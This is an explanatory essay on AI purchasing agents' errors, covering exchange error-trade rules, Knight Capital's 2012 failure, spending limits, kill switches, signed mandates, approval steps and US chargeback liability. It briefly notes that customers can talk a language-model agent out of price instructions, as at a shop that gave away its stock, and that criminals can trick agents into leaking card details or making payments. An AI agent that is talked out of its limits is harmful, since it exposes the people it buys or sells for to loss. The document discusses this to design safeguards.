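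The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets these bands at 20% for most stocks, with a minimum of $3 on either side for any stock that closed at $1 or more. The bands are based on two reference prices, the official closing price and the price of the last ordinary-sized sale as of 7:45 p.m. If a stock closes at $48 and that last sale is at $50, the lower band is 20% below $48, or $38.40, and the upper band is 20% above $50, or $60. The second price is included because companies often publish news after the close, which can make the closing price out of date.

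These bands stay fixed all night, whereas daytime bands follow the market. There are no automatic pauses either, but if orders keep arriving outside the bands, the exchange that lists the stock can halt trading in it until the night session ends. This is a cautious design for a market where many people who could judge a price are asleep. The exchanges regard it as temporary and plan to revise it once they have data on overnight trading.

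### Changing the price instead

Options and futures exchanges often correct the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and a firm that trades one usually buys or sells the underlying shares straight away to limit its risk. If the exchange cancelled the option trade, the firm would be left with a share trade it made only to offset the option.

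When an option is traded at a mistaken price, US options exchanges estimate what it was worth just before the trade, usually from the best prices on other exchanges. They then move the trade price to within a small fixed amount of that estimate. For example, if a professional trader sells a $2 option for 20 cents by mistake, the exchange can change the price to $1.85. The exchange cancels the trade instead if the new price would be worse than a customer's limit price.

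Futures exchanges set a safe range around the market price. Trades within the range stand, and the exchange can move the price of a trade outside the range to its edge. Before the flash crash, CME, the Chicago futures exchange, had set a range of six points in either direction for its main stock-index future. At 2:45 on the afternoon of the crash, its system detected that the next orders would push the price beyond the range and paused trading for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that the price rebounded after the pause. Several minutes later, investors were still selling shares in some companies for a cent.

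Moving a price to the edge of a range leaves the firm that made the mistake with part of the loss, which gives it a reason to be careful. The other side keeps a small gain, so it has less to complain about. But this approach assumes that the buyer still wants the goods at the corrected price, which is reasonable for a trader who can resell an option within seconds, but much less so for a factory that bought a thousand sensors because they were cheap.

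### The sensor sale under a formula

Suppose the manufacturer, the buyer and the third firm all trade on one marketplace that uses NYSE's thresholds for early trading. The last sensor sold for $48, so the threshold is 10%, and the marketplace can cancel any mistaken sale at $43.20 or less. A price of $4.80 is 90% too low, so the manufacturer would get the sale cancelled whether an employee mistyped the price, a data feed supplied the wrong one or a language model wrote the wrong figure.

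The resale is harder to assess because the last sale on the marketplace before it was the one at $4.80. Measured against that price, the third firm's $40 is an overpayment of more than 700%, although the firm got a discount. The marketplace would have to take its reference price from before the first error, as stock exchanges do in large events.

With $48 restored as the reference price, the $40 resale is about 17% too low. Under a 10% threshold, the marketplace could cancel the resale as well and put all three firms back where they started. Under a 20% threshold, it would cancel only the first sale, and the buyer would lose $3,200. The threshold therefore affects everyone further along the chain, though the people who set it may have been thinking only about typing errors. Even at 10%, the buyer might not be able to request cancellation of the resale, because NYSE's procedure is for firms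 that submitted an order by mistake, and the buyer's agent meant to sell at $40. In that case, a marketplace official would have to start the review.

The marketplace could adjust the first price instead. If it moved the price to $43.20, the edge of a 10% range, the manufacturer would be $4,800 worse off than before the deal. The buyer would gain $1,600, and the third firm would keep its $3,200 discount. No firm would have to return anything or make a large profit from the error. The buyer's gain would be only on paper until it found a use for its other 600 sensors.

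The deadline, like the model terms' requirement of prompt notice, could easily defeat the manufacturer's claim. NYSE allows 30 minutes for a request, or up to an hour for a price this extreme if the official agrees. If the manufacturer's staff didn't discover an overnight sale until morning, they would be hours too late.

A price formula also misses some expensive errors. If the manufacturer's agent sold 50,000 sensors at $45 instead of $48, the manufacturer would lose $150,000, but the sale would stand because the price was only 6.25% too low. If the buyer's agent ordered 1,000 sensors at $48 when its principal wanted 200, the order would also stand because the price was right. NYSE's definition of an obvious error includes the number of shares, but its thresholds apply only to price. Most of the mistaken trades that faulty software made for the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 stood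 because they had not moved prices far enough.

### What many agent deals lack

Shares in a company are interchangeable, so the price of the last one sold shows what the next should cost. Few things that agents buy are this uniform. The sensor has a part number, but its price might include delivery next week or next month, a longer warranty, or a discount in return for a later order. Agents negotiating a supplier contract may trade these terms against each other, so the seller might have offered a low price for the sensors in return for something else. A marketplace would have to value the whole package before it could call any one figure an error.

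Even a standard product needs a reference price confirmed by other people's recent trades. A popular stock may trade many times a second, while the last sale of a particular sensor could be three weeks old. The list price is a poor substitute because the seller sets it and could raise it to make more of its sales look like errors. The last sale can also mislead when many agents run on the same software. If fifty copies of the manufacturer's agent sold sensors at $4.80, the fifty most recent sales would make $4.80 look correct. A marketplace could use the middle price from recent sales by different firms, but this would work only with enough independent sellers.

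Some things agents buy come fairly close to meeting these conditions. An hour on a standard type of computer chip is much the same across suppliers, and a busy marketplace for computing time could publish a reference price and a threshold. It could also reject offers outside a price band before anyone accepted them. Neither would be practical for a one-off consulting job or a custom part.

Cancelling a trade is also easier before anything has changed hands. US share trades normally settle one business day later, when the shares move from seller to buyer, so an exchange that acts the same afternoon can simply delete the trade. NYSE has a separate rule for trades based on seriously wrong information about a new issue of shares, but even that rule doesn't let it cancel trades that have already settled. After an instant sale of data, a marketplace could return the money, but the buyer would still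 know what it had learned from the data.

An exchange also has authority over every firm that trades on it. US stocks trade in many places, but the exchanges share a public record of prices and can coordinate their rulings with each other and with FINRA, as they did in 2010. The firms in the sensor sale may have no such connection. A marketplace could not cancel a resale made by email or on another platform, just as Quoine could not cancel B2C2's resales on other exchanges. Agents that meet through an open protocol such as x402 may have no marketplace to complain to.

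## Spending limits, approvals and kill switches

In the sensor sale, the buyer's agent resells 400 sensors within a minute, before any remedy described so far could work. The alternative is to stop a mistaken deal before it closes, or at least stop the agent before it makes another.

Schapiro argued in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable* (October 2012) that preventing a technical error is better than limiting its harm. Prevention is also practical because a firm can do much of it alone.

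Schapiro was speaking two months after software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades while its staff tried to work out how to stop it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. After that, the function would keep sending orders without limit if anything switched it on.

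In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading program that NYSE was about to launch. The code reused a setting that once switched on an old function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight did not require anyone to.

NYSE's program began on August 1. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders reached the eighth server and started the old function. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders of its own and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

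Senior staff saw large positions building up almost at once. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a failing system, and the orders continued for about 45 minutes.

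By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks by mistake. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Cancelling trades barely helped. NYSE reviewed trades in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those priced at least 30% away from the day's opening price, according to KCUR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012). The SEC later fined Knight $12 million.

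A loss may only make a firm careful about the error it has just made. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could fail in a similar way. Schapiro thought Knight's later loss would be a wake-up call for the industry, and the argument for letting mistaken deals stand is likewise that losses make firms more careful.

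The case for prevention is strong here because the missing controls would have taken little effort. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit might have stopped the router within about a second.

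### What trading firms must now do

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires their systems to reject these orders:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
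- orders whose price or size is outside reasonable limits, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

The broker must manage these controls directly, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure. In its review, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

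FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) criticises brokers that still set no reasonable limits, exclude some types of order from their checks, or rely on another company's controls without understanding them. It recommends testing whether a block stops an order. Knight's $2 million limit would have failed that test.

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Without that record, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits on prices, order values and the number of orders before an algorithm starts trading.

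The EU's securities regulator published non-binding guidance on these rules in February 2026. The guidance, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), distinguishes a hard block, which a trader cannot override, from a soft block, which warns the trader but can be dismissed. It recommends checking the running total of the small orders that a program creates from a large one, so that a loop like Knight's would hit a limit. It also says that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

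### An off switch for smart contracts

A smart contract can keep running on a blockchain after everyone who wrote it wants it to stop. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act addresses this only for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, not, for example, ones that sell sensors. Suppliers of these data-sharing contracts must include a way to terminate or interrupt them safely, partly to prevent future accidental transactions. Suppliers must also control who has access to each contract and keep records of its code and transactions.

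Article 36 may be repealed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would remove these requirements, according to *The Digital Omnibus proposal* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by Kennedys, another law firm, says that technical standards would replace the legal duty, and lists the change among those likely to pass. The European Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate the package in May 2026, according to Euronews' *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (2026), so article 36 was still law then.

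Some developers would be glad to see a contract's off switch removed, because it gives power to whoever holds it. A buyer who has paid into the contract has to trust the seller not to switch it off when that suits the seller. An off switch also can't return what the contract has already paid out.

### Limits for a buying or selling agent

No rule like 15c3-5 covers a sensor manufacturer, but the manufacturer could copy the idea. The table applies three controls to errors in the sensor trade, assuming that someone presses the kill switch a minute after the deal.

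| Error | Seller's $45 minimum price | Buyer's $10,000 spending cap | Kill switch after a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling agent offers 1,000 sensors at $4.80 | Blocks the sale | No effect, as the order costs $4,800 | Stops only later sales |
| Buying agent orders 1,000 sensors at $48 instead of 200 | No effect | Blocks the order, which costs $48,000 | Stops only later orders |
| Buying agent orders 200 of the wrong sensor at $48 | No effect | No effect, as the order costs $9,600 | Stops only later orders |

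A spending cap protects the buyer. A seller needs a minimum price to keep its agent from charging too little, and a limit on how much the agent can sell in an hour would help if that minimum were wrong. Both sides also need limits on the combined total for all copies of their agents. If a manufacturer runs fifty copies of its agent and lets each give discounts worth $5,000 a day, it risks $250,000 a day.

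A limit's strength also depends on where it is placed. An instruction to a language model such as "never sell below $45" is closer to a soft block, because the model may misread it or lose track of it, or a customer may talk the model out of it, as happened at the newsroom shop that gave away its stock. A hard block would be a separate, ordinary program that checks each offer before it goes out. This program can be very simple because it only has to compare two numbers. Reid and colleagues describe the software around the model as the part of an agent that turns the model's output into actions, and this software can hold an action back until a person approves it.

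Choosing the numbers is difficult. If the manufacturer sets its minimum at $47, its agent will turn away good customers who want a bulk discount. A $20 minimum would let through an offer that loses $28 a sensor. The minimum also needs an exception for every clearance sale, and somebody has to remember to remove the exception afterwards.

### Signed mandates

A limit inside the buyer's system is invisible to the seller. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, makes the buyer's instructions something that others can check. It records them in mandates, which carry a cryptographic signature so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The original version has three kinds:

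- **Intent mandate:** what the user wants the agent to buy and on what conditions, such as a price limit and an expiry date.
- **Cart mandate:** the exact items and price of one purchase.
- **Payment mandate:** a record for the bank and card network showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Suppose the buyer wants 200 sensors at no more than $50 each by Friday. If an employee is at the screen, the agent finds an offer at $48, the seller signs the cart, and the employee approves and signs the $9,600 purchase. If no employee will be present, one signs the intent mandate in advance, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets the mandate's conditions. An order for 1,000 sensors would not match the mandate, so a seller or payment company that checked the mandate could refuse the order before any money moved. If they let the order through, the payment system's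 liability rules determine who pays.

This would fix the buyer's quantity error, which a seller otherwise cannot spot. It would not correct the manufacturer's $4.80 price, because the mandates record what the buyer agreed to pay, not what the seller meant to charge. Showing the seller the buyer's limit also weakens the buyer's negotiating position, since a selling agent that can read "no more than $50" has little reason to offer $48.

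Wagman accepts that signed mandates are necessary but argues that a signature proves only what the user authorised, not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. The buyer's agent could obey the mandate and still choose nonreturnable sensors at $49.99 from a seller with a history of faulty parts. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would reject, and the situations in which the agent must ask, such as before buying anything nonrefundable. She also wants the seller's agent, the payment company and any later arbiter to be able to check the relevant conditions without seeing all of the user's private instructions.

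A program can check whether a ticket is refundable, but it can't easily check whether a hotel is "close to the beach" in the sense the user meant. Writing out every such preference would take longer than making the booking. More detailed mandates will probably catch many obvious errors but still leave disputes about judgement.

### When to ask a person

Difficult judgements are usually left to a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet currently asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval each time only speeds up checkout.

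Asking for approval only above a threshold is a compromise. Suppose the buyer's agents make 10,000 purchases a night and 1% exceed the threshold. An employee who spends two minutes on each of those 100 purchases needs more than three hours. If the employee is asleep, the agent has to wait until morning and may lose the offer. If the threshold is too low, the employee may start to approve everything without reading it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. They would reserve requests for cases of high uncertainty and for actions that have serious consequences, are hard to reverse, or affect people other than the user. The agent also has to ask for approval before it makes the payment.

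By that standard, the amount of money is a crude trigger. A $9,000 order from a regular supplier with a 30-day return policy may need less attention than a $900 payment that nobody can reverse. An agent can also get around an amount threshold, even by accident, by splitting a large purchase into several small ones. ESMA warns about traders who split up blocked orders in this way. Irreversibility is a good trigger, and so is an unusual price, which would have caught the $4.80 offer on either side.

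Having an employee approve a deal can also change the buyer's legal position. Under the majority's test in *Quoine v B2C2*, the buyer could keep its bargain largely because nobody on its side had seen the price before the programs made the contract. An employee who approves 1,000 sensors at a tenth of the list price has seen it, and if they recognised the error, the manufacturer would have a much better claim of mistake. A careful buyer might therefore reject the offer, but a less scrupulous one might prefer to have no approval step.

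There is little public evidence on how common good approval steps are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers and documents about AI agents. Only six clearly described where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only two clearly explained how to recover from a wrong action, while 37 clearly described records of what the agent had done. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, the findings suggest that developers have paid more attention to recording an agent's actions than to interrupting them.

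Even a well-placed approval step may be too slow when agents deal with other agents. One problem Reid and colleagues identify is that oversight becomes overloaded before a person can intervene. If the manufacturer's fifty agents each receive a counteroffer every ten seconds, 300 arrive every minute. A person can supervise that many only by setting rules in advance and reviewing the exceptions, so the quality of the rules matters more than the person's alertness.

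### Withdrawing permission

Rules set in advance go out of date. An employee may sign a mandate for 200 sensors on Monday and learn on Tuesday that the project has been cancelled. The employee can then revoke the mandate, which means withdrawing the permission before it expires. But the signature is still genuine, so a seller that checks only the signature will accept the order. The seller also has to check a current list of withdrawn mandates, and somebody has to maintain that list and keep it available.

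The problem gets worse when an agent passes part of its task to other agents, possibly at different companies. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an agent working through a web browser can cross from one organisation to another faster than its permissions travel. The buyer might revoke its own agent's authority while a subcontracted agent with a copy of the mandate keeps looking for sensors. A seller that reasonably believes an agent still has authority, and has had no notice that it ended, can often legally hold the buyer to the deal.

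Short expiry times limit the damage an outdated mandate can do. If a mandate lasts one hour and the agent has to request a new one each time, no permission can be more than an hour out of date. But a fault in the system that issues mandates would stop all purchases within an hour. A firm could use short mandates for large or unusual purchases and longer ones for routine supplies such as paper and coffee.

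### What a halt leaves behind

A kill switch works on deals that have not happened yet. The EU rule explicitly covers unexecuted orders. If the manufacturer's 50 agents have offered sensors at $4.80 to 50 buyers and 12 have accepted, the switch can withdraw the other 38 offers, as long as the withdrawals arrive before those buyers accept. The 12 sales remain, and the manufacturer needs one of the slower remedies for them.

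The manufacturer also cannot halt anyone else's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments where several organisations have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm can stop every agent in its own warehouse. On a shared marketplace, it can stop its own agents and ask the operator to stop the rest. On the open internet, it cannot stop the buyer's agent from reselling the sensors. Reid and colleagues conclude that as systems become more open, control shifts away from the deploying firm and towards shared agreements and public infrastructure.

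Stopping an agent can also leave a job half finished. A traveller whose agent halts after booking the flights but before booking the hotel may be worse off than one whose agent finished a slightly wrong itinerary. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped, and had to close them at a loss. Firms can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what a halted agent should complete, cancel or hand over to a person. The traveller's agent, for example, could make cancellable reservations for everything before paying for any of it.

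Sometimes a halt helps cause the error, as when Quoine's market-making program silently stopped placing orders and the exchange's other software kept running as if the market were normal. An agent that stops needs to alert the people and systems that depend on it.

These are reasons to design a halt carefully, but they hardly weaken the case for simple checks before a deal, such as the $45 minimum. These checks catch only the types of error that somebody has foreseen. Knight had controls on its customer orders and on several other systems, but had not considered that the router might keep trading after it had filled those orders.

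## Refunds and liability in card payments made by agents

Spending limits and approval steps will miss some errors. If the customer paid by card, the card company can refund them first and work out afterwards who should bear the loss. The customer then doesn't have to find out whether the agent, the shop or the instruction was at fault. The companies settle that between themselves, and they can better afford to wait for their money. Patrick McKenzie credits card refunds with persuading people to buy from strangers on the early internet. American Express hopes refunds will also persuade people to buy through agents.

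US law already requires some refunds, but the rules were written mostly to deal with thieves and unreliable shops. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy one lamp for $40 and the agent orders 11. The shop charges $440 and delivers all 11 in good condition. Nobody stole the card, and the shop did what it agreed to do.

### How a chargeback works

A dispute over a credit-card purchase in the US usually goes like this:

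1. The shopper reports the problem to the issuer, the bank that provided the card, within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The shopper doesn't have to contact the shop first, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, the federal agency responsible for these rules.
2. The issuer investigates, and the shopper can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. If the claim is valid, the issuer credits the shopper's account.
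3. The issuer claims the money back through the card network, such as Visa, from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. This is the chargeback.
4. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide.

The law determines what the issuer owes the shopper, while the card network's rules determine whether the issuer can recover the money from the shop. If the shopper denies authorising the purchase, the issuer has to show that somebody with authority made it. If the shopper complains about the goods, the shop usually has to show that it delivered what the shopper ordered.

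In practice, the shop bears most of these losses, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin. A shop with many chargebacks may also face penalties or lose its card payment processor.

A cardholder has at least two months to seek a reversal, which suits agents' errors because the cardholder may not learn of a purchase until the parcel arrives. NYSE's 30-minute deadline would be too short in that case. However, the shop faces a possible reversal for the whole period.

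### Why the lamp order is hard to dispute

The credit-card rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) cover goods that the consumer or the consumer's "designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. In the underlying statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1666*, the test for delivery is the agreement made at the time of the transaction. If an agent mistakenly orders 11 lamps and the shop sends 11, the delivery matches the agreement. The mismatch is between what the shopper wanted and what the agent ordered, which the rule doesn't mention.

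The shopper might do better to refuse the parcel and claim not to have accepted the lamps. But CFPB commentary on the rule gives the example of a consumer who refuses goods because they don't match the contract, and these lamps do match it. A download can't be refused like a parcel, and a shop could argue that the agent accepted the file as the shopper's designee. Goodwin still thinks the rule gives credit-card users more room to back out of an agent's purchase than debit-card users.

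Debit cards come under a separate regulation with a fixed list of errors. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* gives the list, which includes unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and the bank's bookkeeping mistakes. If the shop had charged $4,400 for the 11 lamps, the shopper could call the transfer incorrect. The list doesn't cover goods that the customer didn't want, or even goods that never arrived. A network's rules can give debit customers more protection than the law does, but not less.

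### Whether the agent's purchase was unauthorised

The shopper could also argue that nobody authorised the ten extra lamps. This could limit the shopper's loss, because a cardholder loses at most $50 when a thief uses a credit card. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, the limit for a stolen debit card is also $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it. The limit rises for later reports.

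For credit cards, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2012) defines unauthorised use as use by a person without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that someone has permission to use the card. A shopper who gives an agent a card and lets it check out has arguably created that impression. A shop would also argue that the shopper benefited by receiving the 11 lamps.

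Whether apparent authority exists depends on state law. In a judgment published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court considered the case of an employee who ran up charges on her firm's American Express card without permission. It held that the firm had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills without objecting. If courts applied this reasoning to AI agents, a customer who paid for an agent's odd purchases for months without complaint could have trouble disputing the next one.

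The debit rule is clearer and harsher on customers. Under the commentary in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives somebody, such as a family member or co-worker, access to an account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes a program, so a customer might argue that the commentary doesn't apply to an agent. But the bank could answer that the customer gave access to the company that runs the agent, or that an agent on the customer's own computer is a tool and the customer made the payment. The customer would probably lose either way, though Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that no court or regulator has yet decided the question.

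The table shows how the rules would probably apply to consumers.

| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief uses a stolen card | Refund, less $50 at most | Refund, less $50 at most if reported quickly |
| The shop sends the wrong lamp | Refund | No legal right, but network rules may help |
| The agent orders 11 lamps instead of one | Weak claim | No legal right |
| A hacker steals the card details from the agent's provider | Refund, less $50 at most | Refund, possibly less a limited amount |
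| The agent keeps buying after the customer tells the bank to stop it | Depends on state law | Refund, unless the customer benefits |

When a criminal hacks an agent, the customer's protection can depend on who makes the payment. If the criminal tricks the agent into revealing a card number and then uses it, the customer is protected because the criminal had no authority to pay. If the criminal tricks the agent into making the payment, the bank can argue that it came from somebody the customer had authorised. Before any refund, the customer loses the same amount in both cases, and had no better chance of preventing one than the other.

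### What the card networks have promised

American Express has made the most generous promise. In April 2026 it said it would protect customers from erroneous purchases by AI agents registered with it (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). The scheme is called Amex Agent Purchase Protection (Tearsheet, *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*). If a registered agent bought the 11 lamps, the shopper would seem to have a good claim without having to show that the card was stolen or that the shop had failed to deliver.

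The promise excludes unregistered agents and doesn't help anyone who pays with another company's card. People could also disagree about what counts as "erroneous". Buying eleven lamps instead of one is plainly an error. Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that leaves an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The flight meets all the passenger's instructions, but few people would have booked it.

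Luke Gebb, who heads innovation at American Express, told Kubinec that the company already has a dispute process, that agents will improve, and that confident customers will buy more with its cards. American Express is also usually both the issuer and the network, so it can offer refunds without persuading thousands of banks.

Whether American Express can afford these refunds depends on how often agents make mistakes. Suppose it collects $2.50 from the shop on a $100 purchase. If one agent purchase in 200 goes wrong and the company recovers nothing, refunds cost it an average of 50 cents per purchase. If one in 40 goes wrong, refunds use up the whole fee. Because the cover applies only to registered agents, the company can remove an agent that makes too many errors. But in April, when Gebb remarked that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as purchases, the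 company had little experience on which to base its estimates.

Visa's requirements are mainly about proof. According to Goodwin, a company that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep detailed records of each transaction. If the shopper asked for one lamp, the controls should block an order for 11, and if they fail, the records should show what went wrong. Signed mandates could provide some of that evidence. But the duty to keep proof does not guarantee the customer a refund. Goodwin expects a provider that follows the rules to avoid fines from the network, but the customer could still sue the provider for exceeding its authority.

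Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. Goodwin describes Mastercard's and Visa's measures as meant to slow adoption, make users define an agent's authority accurately, and keep transactions secure. As Goodwin describes them, neither network's measures protect customers from an agent's honest mistake the way American Express has promised to.

Chargebacks911, a company that handles disputes for merchants, has warned that the card networks are launching agent payments without a proper way to resolve disputes. It argues that the existing process assumes a person decided to buy, and that fraud systems trained on human behaviour will misjudge agents. The Paypers also reports that the company sells a system for recording what customers have allowed their agents to do. It therefore profits if merchants take the warning seriously, which makes the warning weaker evidence that disputes will be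 common. Its advice to record an agent's authority when the customer grants it is still sensible, and Goodwin independently recommends much the same.

### Who should bear the loss

Several large US banks have written terms that make the customer bear the loss. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, starting November 24. Colliander adds that Wells Fargo's customers are responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions. JPMorgan Chase's terms, changed in October, put all losses on customers who let an outside AI into their accounts. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) similarly argues in a white paper that customers may be liable for purchases they never intended an agent to make. The CBA represents banks, which benefit from that reading, but the commentary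 on debit payments supports it.

The best argument for these terms is that the customer chose the agent and gave it instructions, while the bank did neither. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026), which covered a November panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America has limited agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise.

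Some of the terms may go further than the law allows. Colliander reports that under Citi's terms, customers bear the loss even if somebody hacks their AI tool or it leaks their login details. But the CFPB says in its published answers that a payment is unauthorised if a hacker makes it with details stolen from a company the customer trusted with them. It also says that a contract cannot take away the customer's rights under the statute, and that a customer's carelessness doesn't increase their liability. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge in their terms that the law limits these clauses.

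Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. This has a practical reason, because a customer can cancel an agent's permission somewhere the bank cannot see. But under the debit rule, the customer only has to notify the bank, and the bank cannot delay its investigation while it waits for documents from the customer. Customers are safest if they tell both the agent's provider and the bank that they have withdrawn access.

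California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The inquiry could limit what banks put in their contracts, but it would not by itself decide who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase.

At the Clearing House panel, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There are good reasons for this. If an agent misreads "one" as "11", its provider has the records and can correct the fault for every user, while a customer can only learn to distrust the agent. But some agents run on free software with no company behind them, and a new company may not be able to pay for a fault that affects a million purchases. Providers could also protect themselves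 by asking customers to approve every purchase and its terms, though Goodwin thinks this would make the product less attractive.

The merchant has the weakest reason to pay, because it delivered what the agent ordered. But it may be able to limit the loss most cheaply, for example by taking back ten unused lamps and reselling them. An ordinary returns policy would settle many of these cases without a dispute. Nonrefundable flights, final sales and digital goods are more difficult. Goodwin notes that large merchants can make the agent's provider accept the risk by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

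The card company could refund the shopper first without bearing the loss permanently. It could then arrange the return of the lamps and recover any remaining cost from the provider if the records show an instruction for one lamp. If the instruction was for 11, the shopper would pay. This puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the error, but it requires contracts between card companies and providers. It also doesn't settle the case of the one-hour connection, where the instruction didn't cover the point.

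### When the seller is also an agent

*New Reg E Liability* (2026), by Dickinson Bradshaw, another US law firm, considers an AI ordering system that tells a restaurant to cook 260 chicken nuggets. Kitchen staff can see the mistake, but if another AI fulfils the order and charges the customer, nobody may notice until the nuggets arrive. The firm warns that banks may unintentionally end up insuring such mistakes. But the customer seems more likely to bear the loss, given how the debit rule treats people who exceed their authority.

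A selling agent also makes it harder to establish what the seller agreed to deliver. In Wagman's example, the airline's counteroffer omits the checked bags without saying so. The airline then delivers what the two agents agreed, so the traveller has a weak claim under the credit-card rules. If the airline's agent had said that bags were included, the traveller would have a strong claim, but only if somebody had kept a record of the conversation. According to Goodwin, Visa's requirements ensure a record of what the buyer authorised, but that record may not include what the seller promised.

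Chargebacks also reverse only one payment at a time. Suppose a travel company's agent sells a hotel room for $200 and immediately buys it from the hotel's agent for $180. If the traveller wins a dispute, the travel company loses the $200 while the hotel keeps the $180. The travel company would need its own grounds to dispute the hotel's charge, and a customer not wanting the room probably wouldn't qualify. Representative Bill Foster raised the general problem in June, when he worried that the law might not be ready for payments that go wrong after two agents have settled identity and authorisation between themselves (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Bank Policy Institute*, 2026).

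### Businesses with less protection

Most of these rules protect only consumers, so they would not cover the travel company. The debit rule covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The limits on liability for unauthorised credit-card use also cover business cards, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, although an issuer can agree different terms with a firm that has ten or more cards for its employees. These limits would not help much if the firm had authorised the agent to buy. For billing errors, such as a charge for the wrong amount, a business has to rely on its card issuer's own rules, as BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) explains.

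Large business purchases often go by bank transfer, which gives the buyer even less protection. State law lets a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An exception covers some errors, such as duplicate payments, that the bank would have caught if it had followed an agreed procedure for detecting them.

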